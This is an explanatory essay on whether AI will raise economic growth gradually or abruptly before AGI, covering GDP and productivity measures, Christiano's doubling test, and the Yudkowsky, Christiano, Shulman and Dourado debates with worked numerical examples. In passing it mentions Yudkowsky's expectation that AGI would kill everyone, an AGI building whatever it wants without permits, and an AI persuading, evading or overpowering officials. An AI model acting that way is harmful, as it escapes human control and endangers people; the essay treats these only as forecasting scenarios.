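# Will AI's effect on economic growth be gradual or sudden before artificial general intelligence?

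## What a jump in growth would mean, and where it could occur

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change its pace, but people who study the question disagree about how. Some expect growth to rise a little each year as AI systems improve. Others expect output to continue much as before until a system arrives that can work without people, and then to change abruptly. Still others expect no abrupt change at all. The dispute concerns the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Part of the disagreement is about words, because two people who both predict a "sudden" change often mean a change in different quantities.

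### Output and productivity

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product, or GDP. In its glossary entry *Gross domestic product*, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis defines it as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. "Final" prevents double counting: the flour that a baker buys enters once, as part of the price of the bread. Statisticians then strip out changes in prices, and the growth rate is the percentage by which the result rises in a year. World output is the sum over all countries. (GDP mostly misses what people get without paying, which matters for AI.)

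An economy can produce more because people work more hours or because each hour yields more. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity is output divided by all the measured inputs combined, machines as well as labour, so its growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, illustrates this with three firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator, so Bob has five times Alice's labour productivity. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so the two firms have the same total factor productivity. Carlos has the same two workers and the same excavator as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day, so his total factor productivity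 is higher than theirs.

According to the same agency's handbook chapter, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, labour productivity growth approximately equals total factor productivity growth plus the contributions of more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce. A company that spends heavily on computing equipment can therefore raise its output per hour without using its inputs any more efficiently. US labour productivity outside farming has grown about 2.1% a year since 1947.

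### AGI, and the systems that fall short of it

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition of AGI, and notes that Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that commercial models are already a kind of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists competing definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Surveys of researchers often define it as matching a typical human in most professions. A stricter definition requires matching the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

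The choice of milestone changes forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

"Transformative" AI is sometimes defined by its effects, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. If AGI were defined that way, no system short of AGI could speed growth up tenfold, and the definition alone would settle the question. AGI therefore has to be defined here by what a system can do, with its effect on output left open. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It tests models on ten areas of human cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard, and warns that the score does not directly predict automation. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%,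 with top marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

Systems short of AGI are normally uneven in this way, so calling them "narrow" or "general" tells us little. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore proposed a five-step scale of generality, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes. Economists need a measure tied more closely to economic value. In a report on AI takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2023) measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI could "readily" perform a task if firms would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. AGI is the point at which this share reaches 100%, whether through one system or many narrow ones together. The measure includes the cognitive part of a plumber's job, such as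 diagnosing a leak, but not the physical repair.

The scale gives a sense of how large the effect could be, although Davidson grants that nobody can measure the share precisely and that new tasks keep appearing in the economy. World output was about $100 trillion when Davidson wrote, and about half of it paid for labour. AI able to take over a fifth of that work could therefore add something like $10 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

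### Capability, use, output and growth

AI can become more capable before firms put it to use. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, separate how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability exists, when people use it widely, and when its effects become measurable. Arguments about growth also need to separate the level of output from its growth rate, because the two behave differently. That gives four quantities: what AI can do, how widely people use it, how much the economy produces, and how fast that amount is growing. Any of them can jump while the others change gradually.

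Suppose a country's economy grows at 2% a year, and a company releases an AI system that can do all of the country's bookkeeping. The day before, no machine could do any of it. Using the system everywhere would raise output by 5%, but firms have to replace old software, retrain staff and satisfy their auditors, so they adopt it evenly over twenty years. Although capability jumped overnight, growth rises only from 2% to about 2.25%, a change too small to distinguish from the ordinary fluctuations in the statistics.

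Now suppose instead that the bookkeeping system improves steadily for years, making a tenth fewer errors each quarter. Auditors will accept books that no person has checked only when the error rate falls below one in ten thousand. Once the system passes that mark, firms can stop paying people to check the books, and they all switch within the year. Output grows by about 7% in that year and 2% in the next, even though the system improved at the same steady rate throughout.

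The 7% year is a jump in the level of output, because the country ends up 5% richer than it would have been and then grows at its old pace. A lasting jump in the growth rate affects output gradually. If growth rose from 2% to 10% on a single day and stayed there, output on that day would be the same as without the change, but after ten years the country would produce about $2,590 billion instead of about $1,220 billion.

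A large gain in AI capability could fail to raise output much, even after everyone has adopted it, if some tasks remain bottlenecks. Economists often describe production as a collection of tasks, and a bottleneck, or "weak link", is a task that limits total output because doing more of the others cannot make up for it. Building a house takes drawings, permits, foundations, wiring and a roof, so if AI produces the drawings in a minute, the house still takes months. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), reviewing the growth literature, reports an early result from Aghion, Jones and Jones that automating the production of ideas could in principle make growth infinite, but growth stays bounded by the sectors that are hard to improve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a test from the economist Pascual Restrepo to identify which leftover tasks are bottlenecks in this sense. They are the ones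 whose value climbs without limit as the rest of the economy grows, unless their supply expands. Davidson gives bottlenecks as a reason not to use GDP to judge the timing of AI progress, since capabilities could explode while output barely responds or responds late.

### Sudden and fast are different things

A discontinuity is a break from trend. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes a definition from the researcher Katja Grace, who measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate happen in one advance. If a score has been rising two points a year and a new system adds twenty, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Growth can become very fast without a discontinuity. If it goes from 3% to 4%, 6%, 9% and then 13%, it reaches a rate no large rich economy sustains, but each step continues the earlier trend.

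Whether a change in growth counts as a jump depends on which past trend one extrapolates. Technology improved much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century alone would have called the nineteenth a break, while someone extrapolating from a longer history of acceleration might not have. A continuous change can also be sudden, since an unbroken curve can be nearly vertical.

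The auditors' rule in the bookkeeping example is a case of a threshold effect, in which a small change in capability, price or reliability around some critical level causes a large change in impact. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long expected powerful AI to arrive abruptly, used a nuclear reactor to show how a tiny, continuous change in design can make an enormous difference to the result. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. After 10,000 generations, a reaction that started with 1,000 neutrons has died out if the factor is 0.999, but has about 22 million neutrons if the factor is 1.001.

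Whether the economy has such a threshold is disputed. Unlike a reactor, which has a single multiplication factor, an economy involves thousands of tasks. If AI crosses the critical level for each task at a different date, the many small jumps can add up to a fairly smooth curve.

### Christiano's doubling test

In the February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to distinguish slow from fast "takeoff", the passage of AI from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without such a period before it. The four-year period has to end first because any one-year doubling would otherwise be part of a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow.

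The arithmetic is short. Output that grows at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years |
| 3% | 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

At 3% a year, the world economy grows by less than 13% in four years. A "slow" takeoff still requires it to grow at about six times that rate for four years, and the label has misled many readers. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, arguing that Christiano's slow takeoff could well come at an earlier date.

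A slow takeoff could also feel very abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI replaces human work perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant, total output doubles in the year that AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Growth in the four years before that is about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%, which compounds to just under a doubling. If human output also grows at its normal rate, total output does double over those four years, so the path counts as slow, even though the economy takes only five years to go from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year.

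So the test measures how much warning the output figures give, and only loosely tracks discontinuity. Annual growth of 3%, 3%, 15%, 45% and then 100% fails the test, even though it rises every year after the second. Growth that stayed at 3% for decades, jumped overnight to 20%, held there for four years and then jumped to 100% would pass, despite its two discontinuities.

History mostly suggests that a jump in growth would come with warning. For AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, Kokotajlo checked estimates of world output for any doubling that came more than four times as fast as every doubling before it. He found two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and one, based on very sparse records, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the threshold. A fast takeoff would therefore be unusual by the standards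 of the last five thousand years, though figures for ancient output are guesswork, and no machine could do cognitive work during that period.

The test has two gaps. First, it does not cover Yudkowsky's view. Christiano described the fast view as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, but Yudkowsky replied that he expected growth of perhaps 5% a year until AI killed everyone, with no year of 3,000% growth. Second, a one-year doubling may never come. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls this "no takeoff" and suggests growth of over 30% in a year as the rough threshold for a takeoff. Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that even some people who expect AGI soon think it will only keep growth in the leading economies at 2% for a while longer, or add half a percentage point.

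This leads to four positions on the years before AGI. The first is smooth acceleration, in which growth rises year by year while people do whatever AI cannot. The second is trend then break, in which output stays near its old path until AGI arrives and then leaves it abruptly. The third is a stored-up jump, which happens if AI's capability runs far ahead of its use and the obstacles to using it then fall at the same time. The fourth is gradual change throughout, in which slow adoption spreads the effects of even large gains in capability over decades.

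## The case for smooth acceleration: people do what AI cannot

The simplest case for smooth acceleration is that until AGI arrives, people will work alongside AI systems and fill in whatever the AI can't do. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in an online conversation with Yudkowsky that, because people will do this at every stage, AI's impact on the world should have few thresholds (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021). He was replying to Yudkowsky's argument that complicated systems usually have thresholds, and that people picture AI's future as one smooth curve only because they don't yet know the details. Yudkowsky guessed that the history of AI would have some thresholds because human history had at least one, the arrival of culture.

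A reader who commented on the conversation spelled this out. Suppose that some industry needs 100 tasks and AI can do five of them, so people do the other 95. A bit later AI can do fifteen, and people do 85. The work speeds up, because AI is faster at its share than people were, but there is no day on which AI takes over from people. If all the tasks used to take equal time and AI's tasks now take almost none, each person gets about 5% more done at the first stage and about 18% more at the second. (Real tasks are not so tidy, and economists have built formal models of how output responds.)

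When people can do the parts of a task that AI cannot, AI is often useful before it can do the whole task. A translation system that gets 95% of sentences right is useful straight away if somebody can find and correct the rest. Without people to fill such gaps, many tasks would be like flight, where an aeroplane with 95% of the lift it needs stays on the ground because nothing supplies the missing 5%.

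This argument can also reduce the jump in the bookkeeping example, in which every firm switched within a year once the error rate fell below the auditors' limit. Firms would probably have started using the system earlier and paid people to check its work. If checking takes half as long as keeping the books by hand, roughly half of the 5% gain arrives before the system reaches the limit, and the final jump shrinks to about 2.5%. But if checking takes as long as doing the work, the whole gain still arrives at once. Similarly, a car that drives itself 99% of the time but needs an alert driver throughout doesn't free up the driver's time. So the argument works best where people can split a job with AI and pass the parts back and forth with little effort.

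People filling the gaps AI leaves is a reason to expect few jumps in output, but it doesn't show that growth will speed up. Output could grow at 2% a year forever without jumping. Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill the gaps, and took this as a reason to expect little effect on GDP before AGI. For growth to accelerate, AI also has to take over more of the work each year, quickly enough to matter, and Christiano's arguments are mostly about this.

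### Why humans are an awkward precedent

Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but have had almost none of the impact on the world. If a modest change in brains could make such a large difference, a modest change in AI might too.

Ngo's explanation is that early humans had no other species' culture to learn from, so they had to cross the threshold by themselves, and their abilities then grew rapidly. Ngo suggested that if another intelligent species had existed, humans would have picked up its culture piece by piece and developed more gradually. AI systems, by contrast, enter an economy full of people who already have the skills the systems lack.

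Christiano had a different explanation, which the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Natural selection favoured whatever helped chimpanzees survive and breed, not skill at technology or science, so simple changes that would have made them far better at technology could go unmade for a very long time. Alexander compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions, and an outsider would think the company had suddenly become brilliant. AI companies are always trying to make their systems useful, so we should not expect them to overlook improvements that large.

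I find no test in the debate that could separate the two explanations, 

and both leave room for thresholds peculiar to AI. Alexander came away thinking that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post written to criticise Christiano's answer, ends up only slightly more favourable to a very fast takeoff.

### A slightly worse version comes first

A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. Christiano (2018) applied this to AI in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that before anyone has an incredibly capable system, someone will have a slightly less capable one that would already transform the economy. Christiano expected economic growth to reach perhaps 50% a year before it reached 100%, probably with a gap of years rather than months or decades.

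We can expect someone to build the lesser system because it would be profitable. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay's arguments, including a calculation about investors. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half that sum for an AI that would merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. Developers also choose what to work on, so if generality makes a system much more useful, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get some generality early. Christiano thought deployment would also speed up gradually. Firms are slow to put today's AI to use and would be quick to use very powerful AI, so systems in between should take an intermediate time.

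The obvious counterexample is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which was far ahead of earlier programs. Christiano answered that leaps like this happen when a field passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that this transition will be long past by the time AI matters to the whole economy. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year, and expected it to reach something like trillions. A single project can still improve suddenly by adopting a trick it had missed, but the best systems rarely do, because their builders have already made the easy improvements. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent only $100 billion on AI research in its entire history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

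Yudkowsky objected that money in a field doesn't always go to the right place. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of all spending on machines for travel, and the first nuclear reactor for a small part of military research. This objection seems right as far as it goes, because competition removes the easy leaps only along paths that investors recognise. Examples can't easily settle whether AI will be like aeroplanes in this respect. Christiano preferred to compare it with chess programs, ships and computers, which improved gradually. Alexander complained that there are enough comparisons to support either answer.

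Christiano also expected AI output in any given field to rise gradually until it was comparable with human output. Takeoff would then follow in roughly the time AI needs to double its impact, which he guessed would be about a year rather than a few weeks. It would be odd for AI to overtake people only once it was doubling every ten seconds, because AI that doubled every year would have overtaken them long before. On this view, culture overtook biological evolution when the two were moving at about the same speed. But Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

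### A smooth process that looks sudden

Total output can look ordinary for a long time if the AI sector in the earlier tripling example starts much smaller. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and AI accounts for 0.1 of them, equivalent to about $100 billion in the world economy. AI output again triples every year, and everything else grows at 3%.

| Year | AI output | Other output | Total | Growth over the year | AI's share of total |
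|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 102.9 | 103.2 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 106.0 | 106.9 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 109.2 | 111.9 | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 112.4 | 120.5 | 8% | 7% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 115.8 | 140.1 | 16% | 17% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 119.3 | 192.2 | 37% | 38% |
| 7 | 218.7 | 122.9 | 341.6 | 78% | 64% |

Total output grows at the average of AI's 200% and the rest of the economy's 3%, weighted by their shares of output at the start of the year. While AI's share is tiny, the average stays close to 3%. In year 4 AI starts with 2.4% of output and contributes almost five percentage points of growth, while the rest of the economy contributes about three. After that AI's share climbs quickly, and total growth rises with it. Total output therefore grows at a fairly ordinary rate for three years and then triples over the next four, even though AI output triples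 every year throughout.

This path only just passes Christiano's doubling test. If doublings can start on any date, not just at the start of a calendar year, the first four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. That one-year doubling begins about 6.4 years in, when AI output has almost caught up with all other output. The path would fail the test if AI output multiplied by more than about 3.2 each year.

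If AI output grows tenfold a year, the economy fails the test, even though AI output grows as steadily as before. The first one-year doubling begins after 2.1 years, when AI produces only 11% of output and the economy has grown by about 26% over the previous four years. Checking only whole calendar years would miss this, and the economy would seem to pass. Christiano's original statement also had the condition that output would double over eight years before it first doubled over two. The economy in which AI output triples each year fails that condition, because its first two-year doubling starts more than a year before its first eight-year doubling is complete.

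Alexander uses similar arithmetic to explain Yudkowsky's side. He imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper about a benchmark, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Researchers could later draw a graph on which both years look the same, but it would have been little help to anyone planning ahead.

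Christiano, replying to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, thought that a calculation of this kind leaves out several things that would slow takeoff. The main one is that people can fill the gaps in what AI can do. Together they can produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone, so AI adds a good deal of value before it can replace anyone. For example, a system that works reliably for an hour but not for a month is still useful to someone who can plan the month. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that this limit on task length alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Computers and factories also take time to build, and investment in AI can't keep growing at its recent pace once it is very large.

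One argument against smooth acceleration is that AI systems may be used disproportionately in AI research, where they would speed up their own improvement well before they matter to the rest of the economy. Another participant in the discussion thought that people and AI would complement each other too little to matter, but agreed that a slow takeoff would be likely if this were wrong. Christiano, the best-known defender of smooth acceleration, raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by the doubling test, from about 30% to 40–50%. He put most of that probability on paths close to the borderline, and still thought it unlikely that AI would go suddenly from minor importance to dominance.

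### Is AI revenue evidence for smoothness?

If AI becomes important gradually, it should earn a lot of money before it transforms the economy. Christiano argued in 2023 that this was already happening and that people who expected a sudden takeoff should take notice. He guessed that general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year and $10 billion within another two or three years. Their revenue has since passed $10 billion.

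On the smooth view, AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes. On the sudden view, the explosion could come at almost any point before that. Christiano assumed a range from $10 million a year, which a team of ten might earn, to $10 trillion. That range covers six factors of ten, and he spread the probability evenly across them. By $1 billion, revenue has passed through two of the six without an explosion. This outcome is nearly certain on the smooth view and has a probability of two thirds on the sudden view, so it should multiply the odds in favour of the smooth view by 3/2. At $10 billion the factor is 2, and at $100 billion it is 3. Someone who started at even odds would give the smooth view a probability of 60% at $1 billion and 75% at $100 billion.

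Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, rejected the range. He thought language models were not early versions of AGI, so his view of how AGI would arrive implied nothing about their revenue. He pointed out that the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, but nobody would say it therefore predicts a half-life anywhere from a femtosecond to the age of the universe. Someone who believes the law can still estimate the half-life from other knowledge. Byrnes would likewise estimate AI revenue from what the systems can do and how large the markets are.

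Christiano replied that any claim about takeoff implies something about AI short of AGI. If such AI transforms the world first, then takeoff was slow, whatever happens afterwards. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must therefore believe that these systems will stop short of that, and should be able to say roughly where. Byrnes agreed that they must believe this. He expected AI of the current kind to level off at something like the importance of the internet, as an enormous industry but not a new era of growth. He also argued that a billion dollars was never in doubt, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists were using poor machine translation in the 1990s. Everybody would have made that prediction, in his view, so the smooth view should get little credit for it.

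Christiano thought it had not been so obvious that models trained to imitate text would handle customer support or write useful code. He had doubled his estimate, from 25% to 50%, that scaling up such models would lead to transformation soon. He also objected to people who dismiss each factor of two as too small to matter, because ten of them would lower someone's confidence from 99.9% to 50%.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about the early billions. Many people who expect a sudden takeoff would also have expected AI to pass the early milestones in a range that starts at $10 million, so passing them is weak evidence for the smooth view. But his defence weakens as revenue rises, because AI could exceed the plateau he predicts at the level of the internet. Revenue also does little to distinguish smooth acceleration from the view that AI will spread gradually and never speed up growth much,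 since the industry would expand in either case. Revenue of $100 billion a year is only a thousandth of world output. Christiano accepted that, for someone with Byrnes's view, the whole change in belief might come as revenue grows from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

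## The case for trend growth and then a break: narrow systems fill narrow gaps

Yudkowsky's view leaves room for AI companies to earn a great deal of money while the rest of the economy carries on much as before. He put it forward in pieces, over several online conversations in 2021, but the pieces make one argument:

1. Before AGI, an AI system does one thing that people can't do, or do worse, and people do everything around it.
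2. Such systems improve activities that already exist. They don't open up new activities that need many new abilities at once.
3. Firms take the easiest profits, which lie where regulation is light, so housing, medicine, mining and steel hardly change.
4. World output therefore stays close to its trend.
5. Someone eventually builds a system general enough to bypass the human economy, and the trend ends abruptly.

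Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone, but the economic argument doesn't depend on that. Someone could agree that output will stay on trend until AGI and still expect AGI to be obedient and enormously productive.

### One thing at a time

In his exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky predicted industries that are "mostly human plus one thing that pre-AGI does". His example of a whole new activity was inventing nanotechnology, microscopic machines that build things molecule by molecule. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does a small part of that work. He argued that the rest requires abstract concepts nobody has thought of yet, which AlphaFold can neither invent nor use.

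Ngo's argument for smoothness is limited because people can fill gaps only with abilities they have. Suppose an activity needs ten abilities. If people have nine, the activity becomes possible once AI supplies the tenth. If people have only five, AI can supply four more and the activity will still be impossible. But some activities would be missing one ability and others two or six, so they would become possible one after another as AI improved. They would all become possible together only if AI gained the missing abilities together, which depends on the nature of intelligence rather than on economics.

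Ngo found the nanotechnology example fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to combine narrow systems. If one system lacked enough simulated examples to learn from, for instance, developers could train another to help produce them. Yudkowsky answered that this is circular, because if the world has too few examples to train its best AI on a problem, it also has too few to train an AI that generates more. That seems right for nanotechnology, where real tests are expensive and simulations aren't feasible, but many other problems have plentiful data or answers that a computer can check.

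Ngo predicted that mathematics would be one of these, and that AI could master it without deep general thinking, as it had mastered Go. AI has since made a lot of progress in mathematics. This is only weak evidence for Ngo's view over Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky also guessed that mathematics takes less depth than science. He was far more doubtful that larger systems of the same kind would write correct scientific papers, so success there would be stronger evidence against his view.

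### Easy profits and forbidden houses

Yudkowsky expected most firms with a useful AI system to take the first easy profit rather than redesign their whole business around the system. He said he had trouble understanding why chief executives behave this way, and offered only the observation that rich people rarely want to disrupt the status quo. This is the weakest part of his argument, because he gave no measurements and one ambitious firm can be enough to make its rivals follow.

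Regulation is a larger obstacle. In the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting it approved for sale takes years. If the whole process takes two years, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour shortens it by about 0.1 per cent. He made a similar point about aircraft, whose costs he thought were mainly regulatory, and about houses, which the law often forbids anyone to build. Flawless machine translation would remove the language barrier to trade and hiring across borders, but the legal barriers would remain.

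Yudkowsky thought the world could already have twice its GDP if the law let people build houses and hire freely. He thought AI might raise that potential to four times present output, but the law would still block it. His best illustration is a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations, which he called economically almost worthless. It would work today in a new city with fenced roads and no other cars, but nobody is building such cities. He said that with open borders and no legal limits on the supply of housing or medical care, output might well double before AGI had much effect, though perhaps not within four years. So he expects flat growth partly because of current laws, and not only because of what narrow AI can do.

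Regulation could also create a threshold. Yudkowsky thought that today's economy rewards only improvements large enough to get around the authorities. Making e-gold, an early digital currency, 10% better would have earned nothing, because e-gold was already illegal. Bitcoin was hard enough to suppress that it grew to be worth a trillion dollars. But on this view, AI makes money at the edges of the economy, for example from artificial companions, and little of that helps produce goods such as steel.

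Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He noted that "factories" alone covers a thousand different things. Some governments might refuse to let people build them, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky answered that every developed country rejects open borders, and that their regulators make the same mistakes with almost perfect consistency. But immigration policy seems a poor guide to how governments will treat factories, because governments that turn migrants away often compete to attract manufacturers.

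The researcher Carl Shulman made the fullest reply. In the conversation between Shulman and Yudkowsky, in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he went through the US economy sector by sector and looked for places where the law would allow large-scale automation:

| Sector | Shulman's rough size, per year | What limits automation, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | What robots can do cheaply enough |
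| Finance | Over $1 trillion | He saw room for AI in sales and management |
| Restaurants, groceries and hotels | About $1 trillion | Cheap robots, and systems that see and hear well |
| Software | Almost $500 billion | Hardly any rules on how firms write it |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | Robotics software |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Reaching human accident rates at lower cost |

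A low estimate of these open sectors' output is about $5 trillion, in an economy that produced roughly $23 trillion in 2021. If AI doubled their output over four years and changed nothing else, annual growth would rise by about five percentage points, an obvious break from trend well before AGI. But for the whole economy to double in those four years through these sectors alone, they would have to become five or six times as large, and people may not want six times as many restaurant meals. Christiano's four-year doubling therefore probably requires AI to do regulated work too.

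Shulman judged that large numbers of very capable chatbots would be enough to more than double GDP, even allowing for the tendency of spending to shift towards whatever remains slow and expensive to produce. The chatbots would work in sales, give advice and coach manual workers through unfamiliar jobs. A licensed doctor or lawyer could pass on a chatbot's advice and serve many more clients without any change in the law.

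Yudkowsky objected that this kind of reasoning would have failed in early 2020, because it would have predicted that some country would build vaccine factories well ahead of approval and sell the doses to whoever would pay. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that he had correctly bet on vaccines arriving unusually fast. He also pointed out that past growth figures already include the effects of a normal amount of folly. Governments blocked good ideas throughout the twentieth century and output still grew, so a much more powerful technology should have a larger effect even after the usual losses. I think Shulman has the better argument on whether regulation blocks nearly everything, but he doesn't show that AI short of AGI will be good enough to do the work that regulation allows.

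### Dourado's version, without the break

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado reached a similar forecast by asking what AI could do for four large industries. Housing costs in big cities depend mostly on land-use policy. New energy projects face years of permits, lawsuits and public opposition. In transport, the US government had resisted cutting cargo train crews by even one person. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction within the industry. Computers, the internet and smartphones had fixed none of these problems, and Dourado saw little reason to think AI would.

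Dourado was sure that AI would disrupt the media, which needs no permits. But media is only about 2% of world output. If AI produced all of it for nothing, the world could put the freed labour and equipment to other uses and raise output once, by roughly 2%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Dourado recalled watching a jerky online video as a teenager in the late 1990s and deciding the technology had no future. He was wrong, but he thinks he would have been right to say that online video would never contribute much to economic growth.

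Dourado acknowledged that he had covered only four industries. The ones he left out include manufacturing, finance and software, where Shulman saw the most room. Even if he is right about the whole economy, his argument supports small effects throughout and gives no reason to expect a jump later. He concluded that stagnation would continue "no matter how good AI models get", unless people did the political work of removing the obstacles. An AGI that obeyed the law would still have to wait for planning permission. Dourado's forecast leads to Yudkowsky's only if an AI can persuade, evade or overpower the people who refuse permission.

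### Why output in particular should stay on its track

Yudkowsky doesn't generally expect smooth curves, but he makes an exception for world GDP because it adds up more small things than almost any other figure. In a later conversation with Christiano, he added that production has many stages where separate lines of products have to come together, so a leap in one component does little for the total. Discussing Amazon's warehouses with Shulman, he observed that a tenfold fall in warehouse costs would not by itself let the company ship ten times as much. Shulman replied that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had much market share to win. But sales that Amazon takes from other shops add to total output only to the extent that Amazon uses fewer resources to make them.

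Yudkowsky's two reasons support different conclusions. Adding up thousands of small things explains why nobody notices when one of them jumps, but not why growth would stay at its old rate. If AI made most of those things improve twice as fast, their sum would also grow twice as fast, and the curve would still be smooth. Only the bottlenecks could keep total growth near 3% while AI transformed a large part of the work, so Yudkowsky's argument holds only if they are severe and widespread. How severe they are depends on how easily firms and customers can replace what is scarce with what has become cheap, and economists can estimate that.

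He thinks an AGI would break the growth trend because it would not need the other components, so nothing in the human economy would hold it back. His usual example is an AI that designs its own molecular machinery and builds whatever it wants from raw materials, without suppliers, customers or permits.

### Why he expects a threshold

Christiano expects smooth growth because earlier, slightly worse versions of a technology should have slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky agreed that earlier versions would exist but denied that their effects would be nearly as large. He argued that an AI could have 95% of the technology of a later one and less than 10% of its impact. As examples, he said that no company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas became a tenth as valuable as Amazon, and that no digital currency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas was carrying a tenth of its transactions a year earlier.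 AlphaGo also broke the trend in Go while using mostly existing techniques.

Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Building a nuclear power plant requires mastery of physics, chemistry, metallurgy and the behaviour of heat, and no animal evolved to master all of these. Human ancestors evolved to chip stone axes and outwit one another, and the resulting brains turned out to be general enough to learn the rest. He concluded that a modest change in design can bring competence in many fields at once.

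Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for technology, while AI companies are. That difference affects how early someone finds a small change with huge consequences. Yudkowsky granted that progress should look somewhat different when people aim at generality directly, but he insisted that if evolution found such a change, then such changes exist, and AI developers could find one too. His argument establishes that possibility, but it gives no reason to think AI will be of little use until then. Developers may find many less general systems that are already worth a lot, and today's systems learn from far more human knowledge than any chimpanzee could.

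Christiano asked for an example other than nuclear weapons of a technology with the sort of sudden impact Yudkowsky had in mind. He regarded nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what was plausible, and even they took the US years and tens of billions of dollars. Shulman added that the large gains in destructive power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the first that flew properly. Christiano replied that it had to become much better before it mattered, and that aviation turned into an ordinary industry along the way. On economic impact, the record favours Christiano, because a first working version is usually a poor product. Yudkowsky's fallback is that AGI will be unlike other technologies, which he said was why he feared it more than coal, nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

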